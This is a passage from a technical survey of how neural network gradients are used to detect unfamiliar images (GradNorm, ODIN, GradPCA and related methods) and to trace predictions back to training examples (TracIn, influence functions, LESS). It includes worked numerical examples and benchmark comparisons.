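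On CIFAR-10, the unconstrained gradients scored only 0.020 higher than the latent losses. The constrained VAE's gradient loss scored 0.064 higher than the ordinary VAE's latent loss. This suggests that the constraint produces much of the gain, although the two experiments also differ in how they turn gradients into scores.

Some evidence suggests that unconstrained gradients carry useful information. For a VAE trained on the digit 5, the size of the gradient alone separated 5s from other digits better than the reconstruction error or the latent loss did, without a classifier. The 2019 work on image quality included a similar test on traffic signs, with blurred signs as the training anomalies. In all six test conditions, a classifier that used gradients was about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than one that used latent values.

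### Where the benchmark stands now

GradCon had the best average AUROC on CIFAR-10 in its 2020 comparison, but that average was only 0.664, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Autoencoders trained from scratch have improved only moderately since then. In September 2026, Yamaç and colleagues reported 0.717, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method they tested.

Yamaç and colleagues train the autoencoder on altered copies of normal images. Its output must be close to the original and far from the altered copy, so it learns not to reproduce whatever it receives. This directly addresses the weakness of reconstruction error and needs no gradients at test time. However, they chose which version of each network to keep using a validation set that contained anomalies, which a user without examples of anomalies couldn't do.

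Networks pretrained on other images do far better. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, tested a simple method that uses features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to measure how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours among the normal ones. It scored 0.939 on CIFAR-10 without further training, and the best method in their comparison, Transformaly, scored 0.983.

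The pretrained networks had much more information than GradCon's autoencoder, so these results don't show that activations are inherently better than gradients. ImageNet contains many photographs of cars, ships, dogs and other CIFAR-10 subjects, while the autoencoder learned from a single class. On MNIST, whose digits look nothing like ImageNet photographs, the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.960, slightly below GradCon's 0.973.

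## Gradient size as a test for unfamiliar inputs

GradCon needs an autoencoder trained for the purpose, but the weight gradients of an ordinary classifier can also help detect unfamiliar images. The simplest method is to backpropagate a loss for each new image and measure the size of the gradient. Two groups tried this and reported good results, although they made opposite predictions. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar images to have larger gradients. A year later, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm, which treats an image as familiar if its gradient is large.

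### Two opposite predictions

Lee and AlRegib reasoned that a trained network should need only a small update for an image like those it has already seen. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network trained on the digits 0 and 6, which would have to learn about straight lines to represent a 1.

The correct label for a new input is unknown, so Lee and AlRegib used a label that marks every class as correct. Their loss turns each logit into a separate probability, without softmax, and compares it with 1. They trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits and computed gradients for new digits and for images from four other datasets, including photographs and house numbers. The gradients were clearly smaller for the new digits than for the other images, though the gap varied by layer.

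GradNorm instead compares the softmax probabilities with a uniform target, which gives each of the *C* classes a probability of 1/*C*. A network usually puts most of the probability for a familiar image on one class, which is far from uniform, so the gradient is large. If the network spreads the probability for an unfamiliar image more evenly, the gradient is smaller.

The two predictions are compatible in principle because the gradient of a loss generally grows with the gap between the prediction and the target, and the two methods use different targets.

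### The score in the last layer

GradNorm normally uses only the weights of the last layer, which turn the hidden values $h_i$ into logits. As with any cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, here $p_k - 1/C$. The weight that connects hidden value *i* to logit *k* has a derivative equal to this number times the incoming value $h_i$. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all these derivatives:

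$$S = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \left| h_i \left( p_k - \frac{1}{C} \right) \right| = \left( \sum_i |h_i| \right) \left( \sum_k \left| p_k - \frac{1}{C} \right| \right)$$

The score is thus the size of the hidden vector multiplied by the total distance of the probabilities from uniform.

Suppose a network has four classes. A familiar image has a hidden size of 10, and an unfamiliar one has a hidden size of 6. The gradient sizes for two different targets are:

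| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 10 | 6 |
| Probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Distance from uniform | 1.44 | 0.30 |
| Gradient size, uniform target | 14.4 | 1.8 |
| Distance from the predicted class | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Gradient size, predicted class as target | 0.6 | 7.2 |

With the same network and images, changing the target reverses which group has the larger gradients. Huang and colleagues observed this on ImageNet. When the target was the predicted class, familiar images tended to have smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On SUN, a set of scene photographs, FPR95 rose from 46% with the uniform target to about 95% with the predicted class, which is the level of chance.

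The formula may explain why the uniform target works better. Familiar images tended to have larger hidden vectors in this network. With the uniform target, the distance is larger for these images too, so both factors increase the gradient. With the predicted class as the target, the distance is smaller, so the two factors partly offset each other.

### The label that marks every class

The target doesn't fully explain Lee and AlRegib's result, because with their label either the familiar or the unfamiliar image can have the larger gradient in the last layer. If each image's logits in the example average zero, their label gives gradient sizes of 5.8 for the familiar image and 3.0 for the unfamiliar one. Adding 5 to every logit of the familiar image reduces its gradient size to 0.16, although this shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the training loss.

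Lee and AlRegib also measured gradients in every layer, and these depend partly on the values entering the layer. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, while photographs have bright pixels nearly everywhere. The photographs may therefore have had larger gradients in the early layers partly because they are brighter, regardless of whether the network had the features to represent them.

Their detector didn't depend on whether unfamiliar images produced larger or smaller gradients. They recorded the gradient size for each set of weights and trained a small network on these sizes to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.998. However, its training data included images from the same house-number dataset used in the test, and a user would rarely have such examples. When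 Huang and colleagues trained this kind of detector with random noise as the unfamiliar examples, its FPR95 was 15 percentage points worse than GradNorm's.

Newer work still cites both claims. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites a finding that gradients are larger and more erratic for unfamiliar images, and also cites GradNorm as support for the value of gradients, but does not discuss their opposite findings about gradient size.

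### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a large residual network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from four datasets of plants and animals, scenes and textures, with no classes in common with ImageNet. The average results were:

| Detector | What it measures | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Highest softmax probability | 76.96% | 0.793 |
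| Energy score | Overall level of the logits | 71.03% | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the features from each class's average | 81.69% | 0.620 |
| GradNorm | Size of the last layer's gradient | 54.70% | 0.863 |

The energy score is $\log \sum_k e^{s_k}$, where $s_k$ are the logits, and is usually higher for familiar images. GradNorm did clearly better than the energy score on this network, but still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

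GradNorm worked better with the gradient of the last layer alone (AUROC 0.863) than with the gradient of all the weights (0.811). The AUROC was 0.764 with the weights of the first block of layers and 0.851 with those of the fourth and last block. Adding up the absolute values of the derivatives gave an FPR95 up to 22 points lower than the usual square root of the sum of squares, which gives more weight to the largest derivatives.

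The advantage over the energy score was less clear on another network, DenseNet-121. GradNorm's FPR95 was again much lower (41.0% against 51.3%), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.881 against 0.873). GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Tripling the width of a 101-layer network lowered the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789.

Both factors contributed on ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.747 using only the size of the hidden features, 0.817 using only the output's distance from uniform, and 0.863 using their product. Huang and colleagues present this as a strength of gradients, which combine information from the features and the output.

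### Does the score need a gradient?

The last-layer GradNorm score can be calculated exactly without backpropagation, because it depends only on hidden values and probabilities that the network computes in the forward pass. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) argues that GradNorm works because it combines these two quantities, not because gradients carry special information.

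To test this, they designed several other gradient scores. The best known, ExGrad, computes the gradient with each class in turn as the label, measures its size, and averages the sizes using the network's own probabilities as weights. In the last layer this gives

$$S_{EG} = 2 \left( \sum_i |h_i| \right) \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)$$

The second sum is small when one class has nearly all the probability. In the four-class example, ExGrad gives 1.2 for the familiar image and 8.6 for the unfamiliar one, so a large value indicates an unfamiliar image. GradNorm also measures the size of weight gradients, but a large GradNorm value indicates a familiar image.

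Igoe and colleagues compared the scores on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, using each dataset in turn as the familiar one and the other two as unfamiliar. The average AUROCs over the six pairs, and over the four unfamiliar datasets for ImageNet, were:

| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| GradNorm, all layers | 0.892 | n/a |
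| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Distance from uniform alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Hidden size times energy score | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets, GradNorm did better without the factor that measures the size of the hidden features. The other factor, the softmax output's distance from uniform, beat the full score on five of the six dataset pairs, although the difference in averages was small compared with the variation between pairs. Plain softmax confidence did almost as well.

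On ImageNet, however, removing the hidden size lowered the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.816, so this factor was useful. But a score that isn't based on gradients, the hidden size times the energy score, beat GradNorm on all four unfamiliar datasets. Measuring the hidden size differently raised that score's AUROC further, to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose this version using the test data, so the number is probably too high.

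Igoe and colleagues also questioned Lee and AlRegib's explanation that large gradients reveal missing features. A gradient for one image shows how to change the output for that image, which may not require learning any general feature. They therefore added one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss, so that the weights would also have to work for those images. If the gradient measured missing features, the whole network's gradient should detect unfamiliar images better than the last layer's. It did worse, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.925.

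This is evidence against using the total gradient size as a measure of missing features. It doesn't rule out useful information in earlier layers, because a few layers with large gradients can dominate the total. Lee and AlRegib avoided this problem by keeping a separate number for each set of weights. The criticism of GradNorm is stronger because the last-layer formula is exact and doesn't depend on experimental results.

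### ODIN: changing the input before scoring it

ODIN, a method from 2018, uses the input gradient instead of the weight gradient. It has three steps:

1. Divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, and compute the softmax probability of the predicted class.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels and change each one by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this probability.
3. Run the altered image through the network and use its highest softmax probability as the score.

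Huang and colleagues explain that this step widens the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The size of the gradient determines how much the score rises. For a small step,

$$\log p(\tilde{x}) \approx \log p(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

where *p* is the probability of the predicted class and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image. With ε = 0.001, an image whose absolute derivatives add up to 100 has its probability multiplied by about 1.11. If they add up to 20, the factor is only about 1.02. ODIN's second step therefore helps if familiar images have larger input gradients. The temperature matters because the softmax probability of a very confident prediction is saturated and would otherwise have almost no gradient.

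Unlike last-layer GradNorm, ODIN needs a backward pass through the whole network and a second forward pass. Its average FPR95 on Huang and colleagues' ImageNet test was 72.99%, modestly better than softmax confidence.

### Results on a common benchmark

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. They divided the unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" sets. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other kinds of objects, while the far ones include digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the division reflects how hard the images were to detect. The AUROCs, near and then far, include:

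| Familiar images | GradNorm | Softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549, 0.576 | 0.880, 0.907 | 0.829, 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701, 0.691 | 0.803, 0.778 | 0.799, 0.793 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.728, 0.843 | 0.833, 0.901 | 0.803, 0.917 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.730, 0.903 | 0.760, 0.852 | 0.748, 0.895 |

On CIFAR-10, GradNorm was barely better than guessing. It beat softmax confidence only on far images with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a setting similar to the one Huang and colleagues used. ASH still did better there, with the best result of 0.957. It removes some of the network's hidden values and rescales the rest before computing a score.

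GradNorm did better relative to softmax confidence when the familiar images included altered ones. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, noisy and artistic versions of ImageNet classes and counted them as familiar because they still showed the same classes. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 0.608 for near and 0.723 for far images, while GradNorm's fell to 0.627 and 0.835.

### Why the results depend on the network and the dataset

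GradNorm's two factors help explain the poor results on CIFAR-10. The distance from uniform has a ceiling, so it changes little between two fairly confident predictions. With ten classes, it is 1.78 when the top class has a probability of 0.99 and the rest is spread evenly, and 1.60 when the top class has 0.90. Suppose a familiar image has the higher probability and a hidden size of 10, while an unfamiliar image has the lower probability and a hidden size of 12. Their GradNorm scores are 17.8 and 19.2, so GradNorm wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, even though softmax confidence would rank the two correctly.

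This seems to happen in some small networks. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the last block of ResNet-18 and two other networks can produce large features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Existing detectors improved when they used the feature size from a better-chosen block instead. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Since softmax confidence separated their images well and GradNorm did not, the size of the hidden features probably cancelled out much of the information in the probabilities.

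GradNorm's results can change with the network even when the familiar images stay the same. Igoe and colleagues tested it on a different CIFAR-10 classifier, where it reached 0.995 on house numbers and 0.913 on handwritten digits. Both datasets are among the far images on which GradNorm averaged only 0.576 in OpenOOD.

A detector can also remove only part of the feature size's influence. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) do this in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adjusting the amount for each dataset. They report that this makes familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate.

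Park and colleagues also measured curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change, and found it consistently larger for unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction was about 6 times as large for near images as for familiar ones, and about 17 times as large for far images. Computing curvature for all the weights takes a lot of computation, so their detector uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the hidden features. Although this curvature is defined through derivatives, calculating it again needs only a forward pass. The calculation starts from the curvature with respect to the logits, whose diagonal entries add up to $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, the probability factor in ExGrad.

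How well a detector works depends on the network's training method as well as its architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors, including GradNorm, on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. No detector was best for all of them. Some methods that improve accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compressed the features and made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate. So a detector that works well on one ResNet-50 may do badly on a more accurate one.

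Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, linked the detectors' rankings to how tightly a network clusters its features. In some networks, all images of a class have nearly the same features, and those features align with the classifier's weights for that class. Detectors that compare an image with class averages or decision boundaries do better in these networks. Gradient-based detectors do relatively better when the clusters are looser, as in the fine-tuned vision transformers they tested.

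Even on those transformers, GradNorm reached the leading group of detectors in only one setting. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first removed feature directions that vary little within the predicted class, it reached that group in four settings. This suggests that some of the information in the features had been making the score less effective. However, the link between clustering and rankings is a correlation, and they didn't vary the clustering directly to see whether the rankings changed.

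The Mahalanobis distance was the weakest detector in Huang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) found that later versions of it worked best for six of eight ImageNet classifiers. These versions first scale all feature vectors to the same length, which removes the size information that GradNorm relies on. The test uses 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of its classes, so the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones. The best combination of classifier and detector still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. None of the 21 detectors tested on these classifiers uses the size of a gradient.

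## Gradient direction as a way to compare inputs

The size of a weight gradient shows how strongly an image would change a network's weights, but not in which direction. Two images with equally large gradients may change the weights in the same direction or in unrelated ones. Comparing the directions shows whether the network handles the two images similarly. Researchers use this comparison to detect unfamiliar images and to find the training examples that influenced a prediction.

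### What a dot product of gradients measures

A training step that raises the output for one input also changes the output for others, because all of them share the same weights. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use this side effect to measure how similar two inputs are to the network. To raise the output $f(x)$ by a small amount ε, they change the weights by $\varepsilon \nabla f(x) / \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. To first order, the output for another input $x'$ then changes by

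$$\varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two weight gradients, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If it is large and positive, a step on one input moves the other's output in the same direction. If it is close to zero, the step barely changes the other's output.

The small network from the beginning, which computes ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), illustrates this. At (2, 1), the gradient for the hidden weights is (2, 1) for the first unit and (4, 2) for the second. At (1, 2), it is (1, 2) and (0, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is 2·1 + 1·2 + 4·0 + 2·0 = 4. Adding 0.01 times the gradient at (2, 1) to the weights, which raised the score at (2, 1) to 4.25, also raises the score at (1, 2) from 1 to 1.04, an increase of 0.01 times the dot product.

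The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the table of these products for every pair of inputs. With two more inputs, the table for this network is:

| | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 25 | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | 35 | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The cosine similarity of the gradients is 0.99 for the first two inputs and for the last two, but only 0.27 to 0.36 for pairs with one input from each group. The inputs themselves are less clearly separated, since (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.80. The gradients separate them better because the second hidden unit is on for one and off for the other. Charpiat and colleagues show that, in networks without shared weights, the dot product of two inputs' gradients compares their activations, weighting each by its effect on both outputs.

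Trained classifiers tend to develop a similar block structure, with larger products for images of the same class. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a ResNet-20 trained on handwritten digits. A training step on a 3 therefore mostly affects the outputs for other 3s. This pattern comes from training. In the limit of an infinitely wide network, the kernel does not depend on the labels and stays fixed during training.

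### How GradPCA works

If the gradients of familiar images cluster by class, they should lie close to a space with only about as many dimensions as there are classes. GradPCA measures how much of a new image's gradient lies in that space. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, describe these steps:

1. Compute the weight gradient of a single output number for every training image, and average the gradients within each class.
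2. Subtract the overall average $\bar g$ from each class average.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the results. PCA finds the directions along which the class averages differ most, and GradPCA keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variation.
4. For a new image, compute the gradient $g(x)$, subtract $\bar g$, and project the result onto the space spanned by those directions. The score is the share of its length that remains:

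$$s(x) = \frac{\| P\,(g(x) - \bar g) \|}{\| g(x) - \bar g \|}$$

Here *P* is the projection, and a low score indicates an unfamiliar image. Using class averages keeps the calculation small, because PCA needs only the table of their dot products. For ten classes, that table is ten by ten, however many weights the network has.

Suppose a network has three weights and two classes with average gradients (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The overall average is (2, 2, 0), and the only principal direction is (1, −1, 0). An image with gradient (5, 0, 1) differs from the overall average by (3, −2, 1) and scores 0.94. An image with gradient (2, 3, 4) differs by (0, 1, 4) and scores only 0.17, because most of the difference is in the third weight, where both class averages are zero.

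### A guarantee in one direction

Under ideal conditions, a low score proves that an image is unfamiliar. Suppose the gradients of all possible familiar images lie exactly in some subspace. Seleznova and colleagues proved that an image whose gradient has any part outside this subspace can't come from the training distribution, as long as the gradient changes continuously near that image. An unfamiliar image can also have a gradient inside the subspace, so the test can miss it. If familiar gradients fill the whole space, the test can't detect any unfamiliar images.

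In practice the subspace is only an estimate. A second theorem allows an error ε in the matrix that describes how the gradients vary. It uses the squared score and guarantees that an image is unfamiliar if

$$s(x)^2 < 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda - \varepsilon}$$

where λ is the strength of the weakest true direction. If ε is a tenth of λ, the squared score has to be below 0.78. A user doesn't know ε, however, so GradPCA's actual threshold comes from data and carries no such guarantee. The theorems also apply to activations and logits, so they don't show that gradients are the best choice.

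### Results on six benchmarks

Seleznova and colleagues tested two networks for each of three datasets. One had learned from a larger collection of images before fine-tuning, and the other had trained on the dataset alone. GradPCA had the highest AUROC averaged over the six networks. The results for four of them include:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
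|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.821 | 0.902 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.989 | 0.922 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.907 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| CoRP | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| DICE | 0.347 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.917 |
| Energy score | 0.780 | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

All the methods below GradPCA need only a forward pass. CoRP applies a nonlinear form of PCA to the hidden features, and DICE removes most of the classifier's weights before computing the energy score. GradPCA was the best of these detectors on only one of the four networks, but it was consistent and never failed badly. DICE did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10, as did the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet.

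GAIA, which checks gradient attribution maps for irregularities, was the best detector on the two CIFAR networks without pretraining. It reached 0.971 on CIFAR-10 and 0.886 on CIFAR-100. Gradient methods therefore came first on three of the six networks, and forward-pass methods on the other three.

Seleznova and colleagues conclude that detectors that model where familiar images lie, such as GradPCA and nearest neighbours, do relatively better with pretrained features. Methods that look for abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, do relatively better without pretraining. For example, switching from the pretrained CIFAR-10 network to the one without pretraining raised the energy score's result from 0.780 to 0.909 and lowered that of nearest neighbours from 0.989 to 0.941. The networks compared also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

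GradPCA processed 103 to 128 images per second on ImageNet, compared with about 460 to 475 for softmax confidence and 89 for nearest neighbours. Computing the class averages took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor, and storing the directions can take up to 7.5 gigabytes.

### Does GradPCA need gradients?

By default, GradPCA uses only the gradient for the classifier's last layer, which the forward pass already determines. The derivative of a logit with respect to its own weights is the list of hidden values *h*. *GradPCA* describes both the average logit and the largest logit as the default output. With the average logit, the gradient consists of scaled copies of *h*, one for each class. The duplication and scaling cancel out in the score, so GradPCA gives the same result as PCA on the class averages of the hidden features. For ImageNet, PCA on the hidden features would need about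 a thousandth of the storage. With the largest logit, *h* appears only in the predicted class's row of the gradient, so the forward pass is again enough.

GradPCA's advantage over nearest neighbours on ImageNet may come from using class averages and angles, or from having more data. The nearest-neighbour detector had only 10,000 training images, about ten per class, while GradPCA used the full training set. GradPCA's success therefore isn't evidence that backpropagation adds information. Igoe and colleagues made a similar point about GradNorm.

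Gradients from earlier layers, which require backpropagation, improved results on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network. Using the network's fourth block raised GradPCA's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.980, still below nearest neighbours. Another version, which estimates the directions from a batch of images instead of class averages, had an FPR95 of 3.0%, compared with 4.9% for nearest neighbours. These results are some evidence that gradients are useful, but they come from one small dataset, and these versions are harder to use with many classes.

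### Other detectors that use gradient vectors

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also project gradients onto a small set of directions, either class averages or principal components, but feed the lower-dimensional gradients into existing detectors. They take the gradient of the energy score, which needs no label, and rescale the entries so that a few large ones don't dominate.

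In their measurements, projecting a test image's gradient onto ten class averages discarded a part that averaged 68% of the gradient's original length. With 200 principal components, the discarded part averaged only 8%. The gradients of familiar images thus lay in a fairly small space, but one with many more than ten dimensions.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues improved five of the six detectors they tried by replacing hidden features with shortened gradients. The change raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.871 to 0.931 but lowered the Mahalanobis distance's from 0.641 to 0.493. The energy version also required training an additional linear classifier on the gradients, so the input wasn't the only change. When Seleznova and colleagues tested the gradient version of the energy score on their own networks, it beat the ordinary energy score on the three pretrained networks but did worse on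 the other three.

GROOD uses a different kind of gradient. ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, represent each class by its average hidden feature vector and add an artificial point $p_o$ that stands for unfamiliar images. Softmax turns the distances from an image's features *h* to these points into probabilities. The gradient of a loss with respect to the artificial point is then

$$p_{\text{ood}}(h)\, \frac{h - p_o}{\|h - p_o\|}$$

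where $p_{\text{ood}}$ is the probability of the artificial class. The gradient's length equals this probability, and its direction shows where the image lies relative to the artificial point. GROOD's score is the distance to the nearest gradient of a training image. ElAraby and colleagues report that it outperformed established detectors, particularly on ImageNet. But the formula contains only hidden features and fixed points, so GROOD too needs no backward pass.

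*Gradient Short-Circuit* uses the activation gradient to find the 5% of features to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive, sets them to zero, and computes the energy score from the new logits. The idea is that an unfamiliar image often gets its high logit from a few accidental matches, while a familiar image's logit depends on more features. The gradient gives an estimate of how the logits change, so a second forward pass is unnecessary. For example, removing a feature with a value of 4 and a derivative of 1.5 lowers the logit by about 6.

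With a DenseNet, this method had an FPR95 of 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100. ConjNorm, the best forward-pass method in the comparison, had 13.9% and 28.3%. All the detectors ran in the same codebase, with five repetitions, so this is the clearest reported improvement over activation-only methods. But if the altered features feed directly into a linear classifier, their gradient is the predicted class's weights, and the method becomes a form of activation shaping.

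In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) use gradients to collect examples for training a detector of unfamiliar images. They start with a mixture of unlabelled images and repeatedly remove those that pull the mixture's median gradient furthest from the average gradient of familiar images. The removed images serve as the examples of unfamiliar ones.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

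The dot product can also show how training on one example affected the loss on another. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call their method TracIn. A training step on example *z* with step size η subtracts η times the loss gradient of *z* from the weights. To first order, the loss on a test case $z'$ then falls by η times the dot product of the two loss gradients. TracIn adds up these effects over saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

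$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(w_i, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_i, z')$$

where $w_i$ are the weights at checkpoint *i*. If the dot products at two checkpoints are 4 and −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the total is 0.35. A positive total means that the example lowered the loss on the test case, and a negative one means that it raised it.

In a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate of each step's effect on the loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Using checkpoints adds another approximation, which may reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training was more informative than the last one, because gradients shrink once the loss flattens. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), many users nevertheless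 keep only the last checkpoint, and outliers with very large gradients can look more influential than they are.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by changing 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels and ranking the examples by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while two earlier methods found less than half. This ranking uses the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared size, so the test shows that wrong labels produce large gradients but doesn't show that TracIn correctly matches training examples to test cases.

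### Influence functions ask a different question

Influence functions estimate what would happen if an example had less weight in training or were missing. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to robust statistics and explains that they avoid retraining the model without each example. *Traceprop* (2026) gives the formula for the effect of slightly increasing an example's weight on the test loss:

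$$I(z, z') \approx -\nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The Hessian *H* contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula is a dot product with the sign reversed. The Hessian matters because the training data constrain some weights more tightly than others.

Suppose the training example's gradient is (1, 1), the test gradient is (1, −0.5), and the loss has a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The dot product is 0.5, which suggests that training on the example lowers the test loss. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.1 − 5 = −4.9, which suggests that it raises the test loss. This supports the objection in *Integrated Influence* (2025) that similar gradients don't always mean high influence. But the Hessian, the matrix that holds these curvatures, is too big to invert for a large network, and the curvature-based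 formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, though it rarely reaches one exactly.

The two methods would disagree even if both were exact. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and two identical training examples with the loss ½(*w* − 2)². With a step size of 0.5, the first example moves *w* to 1 and the second moves it to 1.5. The loss on an identical test case falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.125, so an exact version of TracIn credits the examples with 1.5 and 0.375. Removing either example and retraining would leave *w* at 1 and raise the final test loss by 0.375, to 0.5. Garima and colleagues see the difference as an advantage of TracIn, because removing one copy can hide the influence of both, but the retraining result is the one that measures the effect of deleting data.

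### Random projections and the choice of training data

Storing a full gradient for every training example is impractical for large models. At four bytes per entry, one gradient of a model with 7 billion weights takes 28 gigabytes. A random projection shortens the gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. A shortened gradient with 8,192 entries takes 33 kilobytes. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two shortened gradients equals that of the full gradients on average, with an error that shrinks as the number of entries grows.

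LESS, a 2024 method for selecting data to fine-tune language models, relies on such projections. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Train a small set of added weights briefly, saving checkpoints.
2. Compute and project the gradients of the candidate examples and of a few examples of the target task. The candidates' gradients also account for how the Adam optimizer rescales each update.
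3. Rank the candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of the target examples, added up over the checkpoints.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient size. This matters because ordinary influence estimates tend to favour short, uninformative texts, as *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) points out.

The amount of data used in the brief first training run also matters. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), using only 0.5% of the data for this run made the selection worse than a random choice. Full gradients also did worse than projected ones of every length tested. The paper's explanation is that projection removes noise and makes similar examples easier to recognize. But a random projection preserves similarities only approximately, so the result may be specific to the paper's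 selection method, which also penalizes redundant examples.

*LESSER* (2026) uses only the output layer's gradient, which it computes from hidden values and prediction errors without backpropagating through the network. On TyDiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, its average score was 0.5 to 9.6 points above random selection for every model and amount of data. On the Qwen3 and OLMo3 models, it beat LESS or came within 0.9 points of it. On two Llama models, LESS led by 3.1 to 4.4 points with 1,000 selected examples, but by 0.8 to 1.2 with 10,000. The gradients of earlier layers therefore helped some models, mainly when few examples were selected.

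### Checking the estimates by retraining

Even a crude ranking of examples can lead to better training data, so a stricter test is to remove examples and retrain. The linear datamodeling score does this with many random subsets of the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that the score tests whether attributions predict the retrained models' outputs. It is a rank correlation, so 1 means the predicted and actual rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

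Approximate methods based on gradient products can take little compute but predict almost nothing about retraining. In *Traceprop*, TRAK, which combines random projections with a linear approximation of the network, scored only 0.029 on a two-class image task, even with five checkpoints, though this is just one small setup.

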